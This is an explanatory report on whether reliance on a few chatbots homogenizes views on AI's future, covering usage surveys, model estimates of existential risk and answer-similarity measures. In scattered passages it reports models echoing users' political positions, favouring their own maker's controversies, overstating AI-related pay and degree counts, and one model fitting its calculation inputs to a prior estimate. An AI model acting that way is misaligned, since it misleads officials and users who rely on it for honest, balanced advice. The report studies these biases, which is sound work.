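# Whether reliance on a few language models narrows thinking about the future of AI

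## Who asks language models about the future of AI, and what narrowing means

A language model is an AI system that is trained on large amounts of text and answers questions in writing. People now ask chatbots that run on these models, such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, many of the questions they once took to a search engine, a library or a colleague. Some of those questions are about AI itself, such as how soon it will outdo human experts, what it will do to jobs and whether governments should restrain it. Because a few companies supply most of the answers, some researchers worry about homogenization, which means that a group's answers, texts or views differ less than they would without a shared influence.

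Suppose a researcher deciding what to work on next, an aide preparing for a legislative hearing, and a student writing an essay all ask the same chatbot whether governments should limit how fast companies develop more capable AI. All three have good reason to ask. The aide, for example, has only an afternoon, and the chatbot gives a clearer account than anyone could piece together from search results in that time. Without it, the aide would have called two think tanks and a former colleague, the researcher would have argued with people in the lab, and the student would have read whatever the library had. Those sources are incomplete and some are bad, but their gaps differ, so the three would have come away with different arguments and different omissions. With the chatbot, each may well end up better informed, but all three may end up with the same list of considerations and the same omissions.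 None of them is in a position to notice, because each view looks fine on its own.

### What has to be true

For this to matter across a whole society, four things have to hold:

- Models give similar answers, both when one model answers many people and when people ask models from different companies.
- People move towards the answers they read.
- That movement shrinks the range of views in the group.
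- The range that disappears was worth keeping.

Each of these can be true or false independently of the others. Researchers can test directly whether models give similar answers (one survey of what models say about AI's future covered 241 models), but similar answers do no harm to readers who ignore them. The answers may also not be similar. For *Could AI Chatbots influence a Government’s Decisions?*, AlgorithmWatch, a research and advocacy group in Germany and Switzerland, ran small tests with the kind of prompts that officials might write. In one case, the model reversed its account of which policy the evidence most strongly supported when the only change was whether the user was supposedly addressing a politician from the centre-left SPD or the centre-right CDU. This did not happen every time, but where it does, staff in rival parties get conflicting advice, and a shared chatbot could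 leave them further apart than before.

People's views can also change a lot without the group's views becoming less varied. Psychologists have long studied anchoring, in which the first answer a person sees pulls their judgement towards it. If everyone had been repeating the same newspaper column, a strong pull on each person could still leave the group with more varied views. *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models* (2026), an analysis that includes 2.1 million preprints, reports that scientists who adopt language models for drafting cite more diverse earlier work, including books and newer, less-cited documents. This only hints at more varied thinking, because people can read more widely and still reach the same conclusions, and early adopters may already have been wider readers.

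Some of the range of views lost to narrowing is not worth keeping. If a thousand people correct the same arithmetic mistake after consulting a model, their views become more alike, which is no cause for concern.

### Agreement, style and dependence

So agreement alone is a poor sign of narrowing. If the aide, the researcher and the student ask whether training a large model takes a lot of electricity, they should reach the same answer, because the evidence is good. Their agreement is worrying when it comes from relying on one source.

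Suppose three people ask the same yes-or-no question, both answers are equally likely beforehand, and a typical adviser is right 70% of the time. If they consult three independent advisers and all hear "yes", the chance that "yes" is correct is 0.343 / (0.343 + 0.027), or about 93%. If they all consult the same adviser, the chance is still 70%, because two of the three reports add no information. An onlooker who sees only that three people agree cannot tell which case applies, and will tend to trust the agreement too much.

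In *Chatbots & Democratic Decisionmakers*, AlgorithmWatch's guidelines for political offices, Helming and Marsh list "convergence" among the risks of chatbot use. Because a model falls back on a small set of standard outputs, several users receive similar framings and recommendations, which creates "a false sense of independent agreement". They advise treating similarity between colleagues who all used chatbots as a sign of shared influence. That seems right as a default, but it can go too far. Models learn from the same evidence that experts read, so agreement often reflects both a shared source and good evidence. A fairer test is whether people working from different materials would have agreed anyway.

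AlgorithmWatch describes a possible case of chatbots influencing trade policy. In April 2025 the Trump administration announced tariffs with odd numbers, and observers worked backwards from them to a simple formula. Several chatbots gave the same formula when asked how to fix trade deficits, with warnings that it was crude and risky. AlgorithmWatch concedes that nobody can prove the connection, and the formula is simple enough for an official to have reached it unaided. Influence from shared sources is generally hard to confirm because it rarely leaves a trace that an outsider can check.

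Differences in style need to be separated from differences in position. Two briefings can share their headings, their tone and half their stock phrases while one recommends licensing AI developers and the other recommends leaving them alone. It is harder to notice when texts take the same position in different words. Helming and Marsh give two chatbot answers to the question of how best to reduce traffic in cities. One recommends charging drivers at busy times, on grounds of efficiency, and the other recommends more public transport, on grounds of fairness. Both are factually defensible, but they differ over what the problem is. If every official received the efficiency answer, worded differently each time, a word-by-word comparison would show plenty of variety even though the fairness argument was missing from every answer.

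Narrowing here means a loss of epistemic diversity, which is the variety of distinct claims, reasons or positions in a set of answers, whatever their wording. A related term, monoculture, describes a situation in which many people or institutions depend on the same system or on systems that fail alike. The word comes from farming, where one disease can ruin every field planted with the same crop. Ten ministries that all consult one model are a monoculture even if they disagree about everything, because a mistake in that model reaches all ten at once.

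### Officials and ministers

The best figures on people who make policy come from the consultancy Penta Group, which surveyed 2,060 people in and around the US federal government between February 3 and April 20, 2026. According to Axios' *AI use surges among policymakers*, 27% said that AI informs their perspective on a topic, up from 17% in 2025 and level with experts and web searches. Six in ten use AI at least once a day. The most common use is reading up on a policy or issue (42%), followed by drafting and polishing documents such as memos and public statements (40%), and 34% use it to brainstorm.

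Together, the 27% and the six in ten imply that more than half of the daily users do not say that AI informs their perspective. They may use it only to tidy prose, but it seems at least as likely that some of them underrate its influence, since many use it for background research and brainstorming, where a person can pick up a framing without noticing. Axios describes the sample as federal policymakers and senior staff, but Penta Group's *What June 2 Tells Us About AI in the Next Congress* (2026) adds "key opinion formers", so some respondents may hold no office.

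Sixty-nine percent of Republicans use AI daily, compared with 57% of Democrats, and 30% of Republicans find it helpful in shaping their perspectives, compared with 23% of Democrats. Thirteen percent of Democrats do not use it in their daily work, compared with 5% of Republicans. Penta Group separately scored candidates in six states' June primaries on a scale from −100 (shut AI down) to +100 (unleash it), and the Democrats averaged −31 and the Republicans +34. The party that uses AI more is therefore less inclined to regulate it. These party averages cannot show whether using chatbots makes people more favorable to AI, because people who already expect good things from AI are also more likely to use chatbots.

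Little is known about how individual ministers use language models, and most of it came out by accident. In Britain, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology released *Plain text copy of Peter Kyle's ChatGPT history* (2025) after a freedom of information request by *New Scientist*. Kyle was then the cabinet minister responsible for AI. The history contains seven questions, including which podcasts he should appear on, what digital inclusion means, and how to explain antimatter to someone without a scientific background. In one question about AI policy, he asked why small and medium-sized British businesses were adopting AI so slowly. In reply to another request, the department said that its other ministers had not used ChatGPT in an official capacity. AlgorithmWatch reports that the government rejected later requests for broader lists of prompts as "vexatious".

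Germany's digital minister, Karsten Wildberger, has been more open than his ministry about his use of chatbots. He told the newspaper *Die Zeit* in December 2025 that he often spends one to two hours a day with them, Claude in particular, to structure his thoughts. He gives the chatbot loose ideas, asks for a structure and two or three more ideas, thinks, and repeats the process, usually four or five times. When AlgorithmWatch asked for his prompts, the ministry answered that he had used no chatbots in his role as minister. In June 2026 *Die Zeit* reported that several of his speeches and articles appeared to be largely AI-written, based on detection software of uncertain reliability. According to Bernama's *German Digital Minister Faces Scrutiny For Use Of AI In Official Texts* (2026), a spokesman then confirmed that the minister uses AI as a working tool and described it as a possible "sparring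 partner". Opposition members of parliament pressed for the models and prompts behind the speeches. The government disclosed neither in its reply, which the Bundestag published as *Nutzung von generativer Künstlicher Intelligenz durch die Bundesregierung* (2026). It called AI a supporting tool that replaces neither judgement nor political conviction, and treated prompts as intermediate steps in internal work.

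Wildberger's account matters more here than the row over ghostwriting, because a minister who asks a model several times a day for two or three more ideas is letting its answers help determine which options he considers. Outsiders can't tell how much those answers sway him.

Other leaders have mentioned using AI in passing. Chancellor Friedrich Merz said he tried an AI tool on a pension bill and was astonished by its suggestions, which went as far as specific wording. *Governments Are Using AI To Draft Legislation. What Could Possibly Go Wrong?* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that Estonia's prime minister, Kristen Michal, uses AI regularly and that Brazil's Chamber of Deputies is making it easier for staff to use Claude, Gemini and GPT.

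The same few companies often supply the models behind government tools, even tools with national names. Switzerland's GovGPT runs on a model from Meta. Redbox, a British government assistant with more than 6,000 users in the summer of 2025, relied on models from OpenAI and Anthropic. Officials were winding it down by October, partly because Microsoft's Copilot had become free to many departments. An in-house tool built on one of these models can keep documents private but still give the same advice as other tools.

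### Researchers and the public

Most researchers now use AI in some form, though survey estimates differ. Research Information's *Researchers’ AI expectations undergo “significant reality check”* describes a survey of more than 2,400 researchers by the publisher Wiley, in which overall use rose from 57% in 2024 to 84% in 2025, and use for research and publication tasks rose from 45% to 62%. Cursor's *Elsevier reports* describes a survey of 3,200 researchers by another publisher, Elsevier, in which 58% used AI, up from 34% a year earlier. The 84% probably includes a lot of casual use, so the figures near 60% are a better guide to use in research itself.

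How researchers use language models is more relevant to narrowing. *LLMs and the Organization of Scientific Work* (2026) cites OpenAI's data for June and July 2026, in which more than 35% of scientific requests to ChatGPT were for reading and acquiring knowledge, more than 30% for writing and communication, and 7% for coming up with ideas and hypotheses. Elsevier's respondents also preferred to do the creative work themselves. This is only slightly reassuring, because scientists who never ask a model for an idea may still use it to choose and summarize the papers their ideas come from.

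About half of US adults use chatbots and roughly a quarter use them daily, according to *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026), a Pew Research Center survey of 5,119 people in February. *Americans are increasingly using AI bots* (Guskin and Schreier, 2026) gives the exact share as 49%, compared with 33% in 2024, though Pew changed its question in between. About four in ten adults use chatbots to search for information. Use is concentrated in a few chatbots. Pew's *Americans report using ChatGPT far more than other chatbots* (2026) found that 44% of adults use ChatGPT, 24% Gemini, 17% Copilot, 14% Meta AI, 8% Grok and 6% Claude.

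Almost none of these survey results cover questions about AI. Penta Group asked about "a topic", and Pew asked about information in general. News is the nearest category to public affairs, and only 13% of adults get news from chatbots. The previous August, Pew Research Center's *Relatively few Americans are getting news from AI chatbots like ChatGPT* reported that 75% never do. But six in ten adults read the AI summaries that search engines place above their results. Someone who types "will AI take my job" into a search box may get a model's answer without having decided to consult one. Such readers could easily outnumber the people who ask a chatbot on purpose, though these surveys cannot settle whether they do. The surveys show that asking language models is common among the people whose views on AI policy count, but not how often they ask about AI.

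### Why AI's future is an unusual subject for advice

People who ask a language model about AI's future seldom find out soon whether its answer was right. Drivers learn when to ignore a navigation app because they quickly discover when a route is bad, but only a few questions about AI's future resolve quickly, such as whether a model will pass a given test by next spring. Whether AI will have displaced most office work by 2040 will not be known for years, and people may never agree on whether a government was wise to slow development in 2027, because nobody can observe what would have happened otherwise. Users therefore get little chance to learn how far to trust the model, and an error that many of them share can last. In the meantime, most of the correction has to come from people who think differently.

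Existential risk from AI is the chance that AI causes human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human control over the future. Informed people still disagree about how large it is, with estimates ranging from well under 1% to more than 50%. An adviser that gives everyone the same answer does no harm when the question is the boiling point of a solvent, but any single answer about existential risk takes a position in an unresolved dispute. So does a calm summary that leaves out the lowest and highest estimates.

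Models may also lag behind developments in AI. The Institute for Government's *Policy making in the era of artificial intelligence*, from a British think tank, argues that they tend to give "standard" answers because people have written less about the frontier of any field, and what they have written may be too recent to be in a model's training data. It gives AI policy as an example, saying that a policy maker with good contacts in the leading companies is likely to have a sharper sense of what should change. Web search has since made training dates less of a problem, but it can't find what nobody has written down, and a lot of what AI insiders know stays inside their companies.

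When Peter Kyle was the minister responsible for AI, he asked ChatGPT why small businesses were slow to adopt it. ChatGPT gave ten reasons, then suggested awareness campaigns, government grants and subsidies, training, and collaboration with technology companies. It didn't mention that some firms might be right to wait. This isn't evidence that OpenAI tilted the answer, since Kyle's wording already treated slow adoption as a problem and a management consultant would probably have produced a similar list. Still, Kyle was getting advice about the spread of AI from a product whose maker earns more when AI spreads.

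Commercial interests don't all favour the same view of AI either. A developer may want light regulation, rules that its smaller rivals cannot afford, or a public that thinks its product is powerful enough to be frightening. If chatbots are making their users more optimistic about AI, the effect is too weak to show up in crude comparisons. Gottfried and colleagues found that adults under 30, who use AI more than older people, are also more likely to expect it to harm society. Young people differ from their elders in many other ways, so this does not rule out an influence. A push towards one particular worry or remedy also would not show up in answers to a question about good and bad effects.

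## What models say about the future of AI

The best test of whether language models agree about AI's future uses a question on which informed people disagree widely. In *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, Kauk (2026) asked 241 models from 33 developers for the probability of progress in AI "causing human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Kauk took the question word for word from a survey of AI researchers that Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues ran in October 2023 and reported in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*.

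Each model had to give a probability, a 90% confidence range for that probability, one cause from a list of four, and a justification of at most 150 words. Kauk sent every query five times at each reasoning setting a model offers on 6 November 2026. These settings control how much reasoning the model writes before it answers. The models had no web access or extra instructions. The 3,330 queries cost about $35, and 97% returned a usable answer.

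At their default settings the models landed close together. In the table, the standard deviation measures how far answers typically lie from their average.

| | 241 language models | 1,321 AI researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Median | 10.0% | 5% |
| Mean | 10.2% | 16.2% |
| Middle 90% of answers | 3.5% to 15.8% | 0% to 70% |
| Standard deviation | 4.6 points | 23.0 points |

The models' 10% is twice the researchers' median and well below their mean, which a minority of very high answers pulls up. The range that the models leave out matters more for narrowing. One researcher in twenty answered 70% or more, while few models went above 16%. Grace and colleagues also cite a 2022 exercise in which 88 superforecasters, people with unusually good records at prediction, gave a median of 0.38% for human extinction from AI by 2100. That question had a deadline and left out disempowerment, so lower answers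 make sense, but 0.38% is still only about a ninth of the models' lowest figure. Someone who asks several models for a number will probably not hear that the risk is negligible, or that catastrophe is more likely than not.

### Newer and more expensive models

Models' best guesses are becoming more alike, with a standard deviation of 5.5 points among models released before 5 March 2026 and 3.4 among those released since. Chance variation between runs cannot explain much of this drop. Even if all of that variation came from the older models, removing it would still leave their spread at about 4.9 points. The newer models' best guesses were not higher or lower on the whole, but their ranges had higher upper limits, which indicates more uncertainty despite the closer agreement.

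Price made more difference than age. Kauk estimates that a typical model costing three cents per million tokens (the word fragments that companies bill by) puts the risk at 7.0%, and one costing $16 puts it at 13.2%. Perhaps more capable models give higher estimates, but price is only a rough measure of capability. Someone using a cheap model may get an estimate about half as high as someone using an expensive one. That difference is small next to the gap between a researcher who answers 1% and one who answers 50%.

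More reasoning barely changed the models' best guesses. Compared with medium effort, the upper limit of their ranges was 2.7 points higher at maximum effort and 1.5 points lower with no reasoning. Models from Chinese developers gave slightly higher estimates than American ones, by roughly two points for a model near 10%, but the overall test for regional differences was not statistically significant. A user who asks a Chinese model for a second opinion will mostly get a similar estimate.

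### Is the comparison with researchers fair?

Kauk's comparison somewhat exaggerates the gap, because each model's value is the mean of five answers, while each researcher answered once. Averaging removes some chance variation, so the models look more alike than they would to a person who asks each one once.

His figures allow a correction. He reports a reliability of 0.54 for a single answer and 0.85 for the mean of five. Reliability is the share of the variation in answers that comes from lasting differences between models rather than chance differences between runs. The lasting part is the same size in both cases, so the spread of single answers should be about 4.6 × √(0.85 / 0.54), or 5.8 points, which is about a quarter of the researchers' 23. This is approximate because the reliabilities cover all reasoning settings, while the 4.6 covers only the defaults. The researchers' answers also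 contain chance variation, but the amount is unknown because they answered only once. If chance accounts for the same share of variation in their answers as in the models' single answers, the ratio of lasting disagreement is also about four to one.

The same reliabilities help to separate how similar one model's repeated answers to a question are from how similar different models' answers are. Two answers from the same model typically differ about two-thirds as much as two answers from different models. One model's answers therefore still vary considerably, and switching models adds only modestly to the variety a user would get by asking the same model again.

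Kauk's use of a single prompt, in English, is a harder problem. Researchers' answers to such questions depend on the wording. Grace and colleagues put three versions to different groups, and the median answer was 10% for the one about human inability to control AI, against 5% for the version that Kauk used. Losing control is only one of the ways in which AI could cause extinction or disempowerment, so its probability ought to be lower. Models may be that sensitive to phrasing too, and their answers, which cluster around 10%, might shift with a different prompt. They could all shift together, however, in which case the worry about narrowing would remain.

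In 2024, a user asked Claude Opus, an early Anthropic model, how likely it was that a superintelligent AI would harm humanity if current priorities stayed much the same. It answered 30 to 40%, and gave the same range when the user regenerated the answer. Harm is broader than extinction or disempowerment, so this does not contradict Kauk's result. When the user pressed for a calculation, the model multiplied 0.8 (superintelligence gets built) by 0.6 (it does harm if precautions are insufficient) by 0.7 (precautions are insufficient) and got 33.6%. When the user questioned the inputs, it raised the first to 0.95 and cut the third to 0.6, and got 34.2%. The model seems to have fitted the inputs to its original estimate.

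Only 18% of the explanations in Kauk's data contain a word such as "survey", "expert" or "forecaster". Kauk takes this as a sign that the estimates are not independent judgements. That is probably right, since the models learned from much the same writing, including published surveys, but the tight clustering of the estimates is better evidence for it than the 18%. The other 82% of explanations may matter more to readers. They give reasons for the number without any hint that it might repeat a survey result, so readers have no cue to discount it.

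The models also had to give a number. In an ordinary conversation, a chatbot can describe the range of expert opinion without choosing a figure, and many chatbots can search the web and run on extra instructions from their makers. Kauk's list of 241 models gives obscure and popular models equal weight and includes many related models from the same companies. His result shows what models answer when someone insists on a figure, which people do, though nobody knows how often.

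### Loss of control as the main cause

The answers about causes were even more uniform than the probabilities. At default settings, 88% of answers were loss of control over AI, 10% were competitive pressure between companies or countries, 1% were accidents and failures inside organizations, and almost none were deliberate misuse. Of the 241 models, 221 answered loss of control in most runs.

This could matter more for policy than the 10% does. A government that mainly fears loss of control will fund research on keeping AI systems obedient and may limit how capable they become. One that mainly fears misuse will restrict who gets access, and one that fears a race will seek treaties. An official who asked models which danger to prepare for, and got the same reply nearly every time, could easily overlook the other two approaches.

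The 88% overstates the models' certainty because they had to choose exactly one cause. A model that rated loss of control only slightly above a reckless race would count the same as one that dismissed the race entirely. The categories also overlap. Kauk's prompt describes competitive pressure as leading people to "cede control to AIs", which is a way of losing control. And a question about permanent disempowerment already suggests AI systems that people cannot control.

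There is no matching figure for people, either, because Grace and colleagues did not ask researchers to pick among these four causes. Perhaps most would have picked the same one. In the closest question, they asked how much concern various scenarios deserve over the next thirty years, and 73% of researchers had substantial or extreme concern about AI helping dangerous groups make powerful tools such as engineered viruses. A scenario can deserve concern without threatening extinction, so this doesn't show that the models disagree with researchers. It does suggest that an adviser who never mentioned misuse would leave out a risk that most researchers take seriously.

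### Everyday advice that favours AI

Models that estimate a 10% chance of catastrophe also recommend AI as a career, a degree and an investment. In *Pro-AI Bias in Large Language Models*, Trabelsi, Shaki and Kraus (2026) ran three experiments on 11 models, starting with open-ended advice and moving on to estimates they could check against records.

The first test used 100 prompts that requested the five best options in investment, study, careers or startups without mentioning AI. AI appeared in 75% of the lists, with an average position of 1.2 when it appeared, so it usually came first. It was in almost every list about what to study or what company to start, in 61% of the career lists and in 41% of the investment lists. No correct rate exists for comparison, and AI may well deserve a place on most such lists in 2026. The prompts also asked what was best "right now", which invites fashionable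 answers.

The second experiment used 2,004 US job records, half for AI jobs and half for other jobs matched on occupation, state, industry and other details. The models overestimated pay by 11.0% for the AI jobs and by 3.5% for the others. Trabelsi and colleagues then swapped the job titles within 495 matched pairs and changed nothing else. An AI title raised the models' pay estimates by 10.2%, although recorded pay for the AI jobs was only 2.7% higher.

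A weakness of this benchmark is that the records give the prevailing wage, the going rate that US visa rules assign to an occupation, area and skill level, rather than what the employer paid. If AI specialists earn more than the going rate for their occupation, which seems likely, the models' high estimates were partly right. The experiment therefore gives convincing evidence that the title changes the estimate, but weaker evidence that the estimate is wrong.

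The third experiment avoids that problem by using counts of degrees and other credentials that US colleges awarded. The models overestimated the numbers for AI programmes by 28% more than for neighbouring computing programmes such as computer science and cybersecurity. The 95% interval is wide, from 13% to 46%, and the gap shrinks to about 15% among programmes with a record for the previous year. The greater overestimate for AI is still hard to explain away, because the comparison is with other technical subjects and the models were given the previous year's count where there was one.

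All 11 models leaned the same way in both the salary and the degree experiments. A student who doubted one model's estimate of AI salaries and checked it with a second model would probably find it confirmed but learn little from the check.

This is all consistent with a 10% risk of catastrophe. Many people are both enthusiastic about AI and frightened of it. In the 2023 survey, 68% of researchers thought good outcomes from advanced AI were more likely than bad ones, and nearly half of them still gave at least a 5% chance to extremely bad ones. But which attitude a user sees depends on what they ask. A student who asks which degree to choose is told that AI is the best bet, and probably doesn't ask about extinction in the same conversation.

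### Where models disagree

Models differ more when the task is to interpret a policy. *When Federal Agencies Pick AI Vendors, They Are Buying Different Policy Interpretations* (Carvão, Adler and colleagues, 2026) compares how ChatGPT, Claude and Grok interpreted a since-revoked Biden administration rule on which countries could get the most powerful American AI systems. When asked what the rule was about, all three described it as a national security document. When given a detailed analyst's checklist, ChatGPT and Claude also found its cybersecurity safeguards, compliance requirements and audits, while Grok still treated it mainly as an export control.

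The pattern held across 91 model policies and 883 other documents on AI governance. Grok typically put more than 70% of its weight on one of five themes, while ChatGPT and Claude were more than twice as likely as Grok to identify several goals in a policy. Two Chinese models, DeepSeek and Kimi, behaved more like Grok. Carvão and colleagues cannot tell whether training, product design or something else caused the pattern, and they caution that updates could change it.

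An aide who uses Grok gets a shorter list of what is in the rule than one who uses ChatGPT, and no rival argument about it. Briefings from aides in different offices would therefore differ, but the group as a whole would know nothing that the ChatGPT user did not already know.

Models also differ in how they handle a user's own opinion. *Advising or Convincing?*, a November 2026 study of how models' positions affect their advice, found that GPT, Qwen and Ministral mostly go along with whatever political position the user brings to a policy question. It also found that Anthropic's Sonnet and a model called Muse reached no verdict in about 88% of their policy replies, while no other model did this in more than a quarter of its replies. Grok pushed its own view harder than the others. The questions were about public policy in general, but if the pattern holds for AI policy, it limits how much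 models can narrow opinion. A supporter and an opponent of regulation who both consult GPT would each leave with better arguments for what they already thought. Their opinions would stay different, but the advice would do little to help either of them notice a mistake.

Some disagreement between models follows their makers' interests. *Corporate Loyalty* (2026) presents strong evidence that models from xAI, DeepSeek, Anthropic and OpenAI tend to describe their own maker's controversies more favourably than other companies'. It suggests that journalists and researchers should use systems from more than one company, or none. Asking a second model clearly helps here, because each model favours a different company. It would help much less on a question where the whole industry has the same interest.

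These attitudes may not be settled. In mid-2024, Bo, Mok and Anderson (2026), in *Language Models Exhibit Inconsistent Biases Towards Algorithmic Agents and Human Experts*, asked eight models to rate from 1 to 100 how far they would trust a human expert and an algorithm with each of 27 tasks. On average, every model rated the human higher, by 5 to 31 points. The models then saw ten past predictions from each and had to bet $100 on either the human or the algorithm. They chose the algorithm more often, and several did so even when the human had been right 90% of the time and the algorithm 50%.

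When Bo and colleagues repeated the work in January 2026 with six newer models, much of this had disappeared or reversed. The newer models were better at picking the stronger predictor, and their average ratings were close to neutral. When they rated one side higher, it was more often the algorithm. A user who asked in 2024 whether to replace staff with software might have got a different answer in 2026, and the answer might have changed again if the user supplied track records. The newer models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta all tended to favour the algorithm. So models' answers can change with the question format or the year and still resemble each other at any given time.

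### Timelines and pauses

The evidence on timelines, pauses and regulation is much weaker than Kauk's. Most of it comes from informal polls by Opper, a company that puts questions to several models at once and publishes the replies. In some polls, Opper shows the models each other's answers before a final vote, which accounts for part of their agreement.

In Opper's largest poll on timelines, 47 of 50 models agreed on a weak form of artificial general intelligence (AGI, meaning AI that matches people across most tasks) by 2028, full AGI by 2038 and superintelligence by 2050. The dates still varied somewhat, and a small Llama model gave 2030, 2055 and 2080 for the same milestones. In Opper's *Predict the probability that AGI will be achieved*, five of six models settled on a 10% chance of AGI by the end of 2026. Claude Opus 5 stayed at 4 to 6%, and one of the other five had lowered its estimate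 after reading Claude's argument.

The models' answers depend heavily on the options offered. In Opper's *What is the time horizon to reach AGI?*, four of six models chose 5 to 10 years and two chose 10 to 20, which put AGI in the 2030s or later. In Opper's *In what year does humanity achieve AGI?*, which offered individual years, all six chose a year between 2028 and 2030. The second question had no option between 2030 and "2040s", so a model could not choose a year such as 2034. Researchers' answers vary even more with the wording of the question. Grace and colleagues found that researchers gave even odds that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047, but gave even odds of full automation of every occupation only by 2116, although the two events are nearly the same.

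Models' advice on pausing AI development can reverse depending on how the question is worded. Opper's *At what level of risk of catastrophe would it be better* asked models how high the risk would have to be for a worldwide freeze to be better than carrying on. Of 47 votes, 25 were for a risk of 1 to 10%, 21 for a lower risk (including six for which even one in a million was too much), and one for 10 to 50%. No model chose "never" or "more than 50%". In another exercise, Opper asked six models whether to pause AI development, and all six voted no.

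Two of the models that took part in both, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, had chosen thresholds of 0.1 to 1% and 1 to 10%. If they also share the typical estimate in Kauk's data, a risk of about 10%, their answers together imply that AI is already dangerous enough to justify a freeze and that nobody should impose one. These positions can be reconciled, because the first question assumes that the freeze works everywhere, while the models that voted no argued mainly that nobody could enforce one and that it would hand the lead to less responsible developers. But a user who asks only one of the questions gets only half of that reasoning, so two staff members could get opposite arguments about a pause from the same model.

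The thresholds varied by a factor of more than 10,000, but the reasoning varied less. Most of the explanations weighed an irreversible catastrophe against delayed benefits in medicine and science, and OpenAI's GPT-5.3 and DeepSeek's V3 opened theirs with an identical sentence. IBTimes UK reports that Gemini and ChatGPT both declined to sign an October 2025 statement calling for a ban on superintelligence until there is consensus that it is safe, but gave different reasons.

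### Do models lag behind human opinion?

Kauk compared models in November 2026 with researchers in October 2023, and a lot happened in AI between those dates. If researchers now give higher estimates or agree more with each other, the table above compares today's models with outdated human opinions.

The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys a panel of AI scientists, industry leaders, economists, policy researchers and skilled forecasters. Its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that in spring 2026 both experts and superforecasters expected AI to have more impact than they had expected nine months earlier. Views inside the industry seem to have shifted too. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) reported in July that these employees were asking Washington to help build a plan to slow AI down. The contrast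 with the models that voted unanimously against a pause is only suggestive, because some of those models came out before this report and a slowdown is a milder step than a pause.

It is less clear that estimates of existential risk have risen. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a mean estimate of 50.5% from the audience at a Harvard event, who answered nearly the same question before it began. People who attend an event on AI and extinction are not typical, and the study lists self-selection as a likely reason for the gap. Shorter timelines don't necessarily mean higher estimates of risk. Between 2022 and 2023, researchers' forecast for when machines will outperform people at every task moved 13 years earlier, while their median probability of an extremely bad outcome stayed at 5% and the mean fell from 14% to 9%.

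In Kauk's data, newer models estimate no higher risk than older ones. Models may still be relying on old surveys, or expert opinion on this question may not have changed much. Repeating the 2023 survey would help show which explanation is right. It would also help to give models the questions that the Forecasting Research Institute already puts to its panel, so that researchers could compare people and models on the same wording in the same month. According to the institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, these questions include the chance that AI directly causes a catastrophe killing more than a tenth of the world's population.

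The way companies make models leaves some gap between the end of the training data and the release. *LLMLagBench* (2025), which estimates the date when each model's knowledge ends, lists Claude Sonnet 4 as released in May 2025 with training data up to January of that year. When asked for its cutoff, the model gave April 2024. People keep using a model for months or years after its release, and it may not reliably tell them how old its information is.

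Web search can also turn up old forecasts. In Opper's *AI Roundtable Poll*, Sonar Pro, a model with search, backed its answer with forecasts "as of early 2026". These included the estimate of even odds by 2047, which researchers had given in October 2023.

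## Measuring how similar model answers are

Kauk could compare 241 models directly because each had to answer with a number. Most people who ask a chatbot about AI's future get several paragraphs instead, and it is harder to tell whether two such answers mean the same thing. Counting shared words can miss agreement, because two answers can take the same position in different words.

Researchers usually compare answers using an embedding model, a program that turns a text into a long list of numbers called a vector. Training on large amounts of writing makes it give similar vectors to passages with related meanings. Each vector can be pictured as an arrow, and the standard similarity score for two texts is the cosine of the angle between their arrows. This equals the sum of the products of the matching numbers, divided by the product of the arrows' lengths. With two numbers per text, (4, 3)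 and (3, 4) score (12 + 12) / (5 × 5) = 0.96, while (4, 3) and (−3, 4) are at right angles and score 0. Identical texts score 1. Real vectors contain hundreds of numbers or more, but the arithmetic is the same.

Two answers can get a high similarity score because they take the same position, or only because they share a subject, vocabulary, length or tone. "Governments should pause AI development" and "Governments should not pause AI development" would probably score very high, since they differ by one word, even though they give opposite advice.

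### The Artificial Hivemind

The best-known study to rely on these scores is *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025). It started from 37,426 questions that people had asked GPT-4 and picked out 26,070 that have many reasonable answers and no single correct one. More than half of the questions in this collection, called Infinity-Chat, ask for creative writing, but 23% ask for analysis or interpretation, 22% pose hypothetical scenarios and 15% ask for ideas (a question can belong to several groups). Questions about AI's future would mostly belong to the last three groups.

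Jiang and colleagues put 100 of the questions to more than 70 models and reported detailed results for 25 of those models. Each model answered each question 50 times, at settings that allow a lot of random variation. Models very often gave similar answers each time (within-model repetition). In 79% of cases, a model's 50 answers to a question had an average similarity above 0.8.

Answers from different models were nearly as similar, with averages from 0.71 to 0.82 depending on the pair of models. DeepSeek-V3 and OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 0.81, and their descriptions of a range of phone cases shared whole phrases. Two Qwen models produced the same motto, word for word, for a social media page about success and wealth, but Alibaba made both, so that example is little evidence of similarity between rival companies' models.

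In the study's most famous example, Jiang and colleagues asked 25 models for a metaphor about time and plotted the 1,250 answers on a two-dimensional map. Two groups stood out, a larger one around "time is a river" and a smaller one around "time is a weaver".

### What a score of 0.8 means

Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues re-examined these results in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (September 2026), partly using answers from 43 models that the original researchers had shared with them. Their most important objection concerns the baseline. Whether 0.8 is a high score depends on what it is compared with, and Jiang and colleagues compared it with random pairs of answers, which score between 0.1 and 0.2.

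The two answers in each of those pairs respond to different questions. One pair might match a blurb for an invented religion with a paragraph about doubling the oxygen in the air. Any two people's answers to the same question, in the same language, would easily score higher on similarity. Jiang and colleagues accept this point in a later version of their paper, where they call the figure a reference for the scale and not a matched baseline.

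Schaeffer and colleagues propose a stricter comparison, using pairs of answers to the same question that express different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. To sort answers by idea, they used clustering programs to group the vectors for 50 questions, and for 15 questions they had Claude Fable 5 read the answers and assign each one a core idea.

| Pairs of answers | Median similarity | Share above 0.8 |
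|---|---|---|
| Different questions | 0.11 | about 0.05% |
| Same question, different ideas (sorted by Claude) | 0.70 | 20% |
| Same question, different ideas (sorted by clustering) | 0.72 | 32% |

Between a fifth and a third of the pairs with different ideas pass the threshold meant to show convergence. They pass because the two answers share a language, a subject, a rough length and a chatbot's tone. An answer that calls time a river and one that calls it a thief are similar compared with everything else that people might write. The score does carry some information about ideas. A random pair that shares an idea scores higher than a random pair that doesn't about 73% of the time, where guessing would give 50%.

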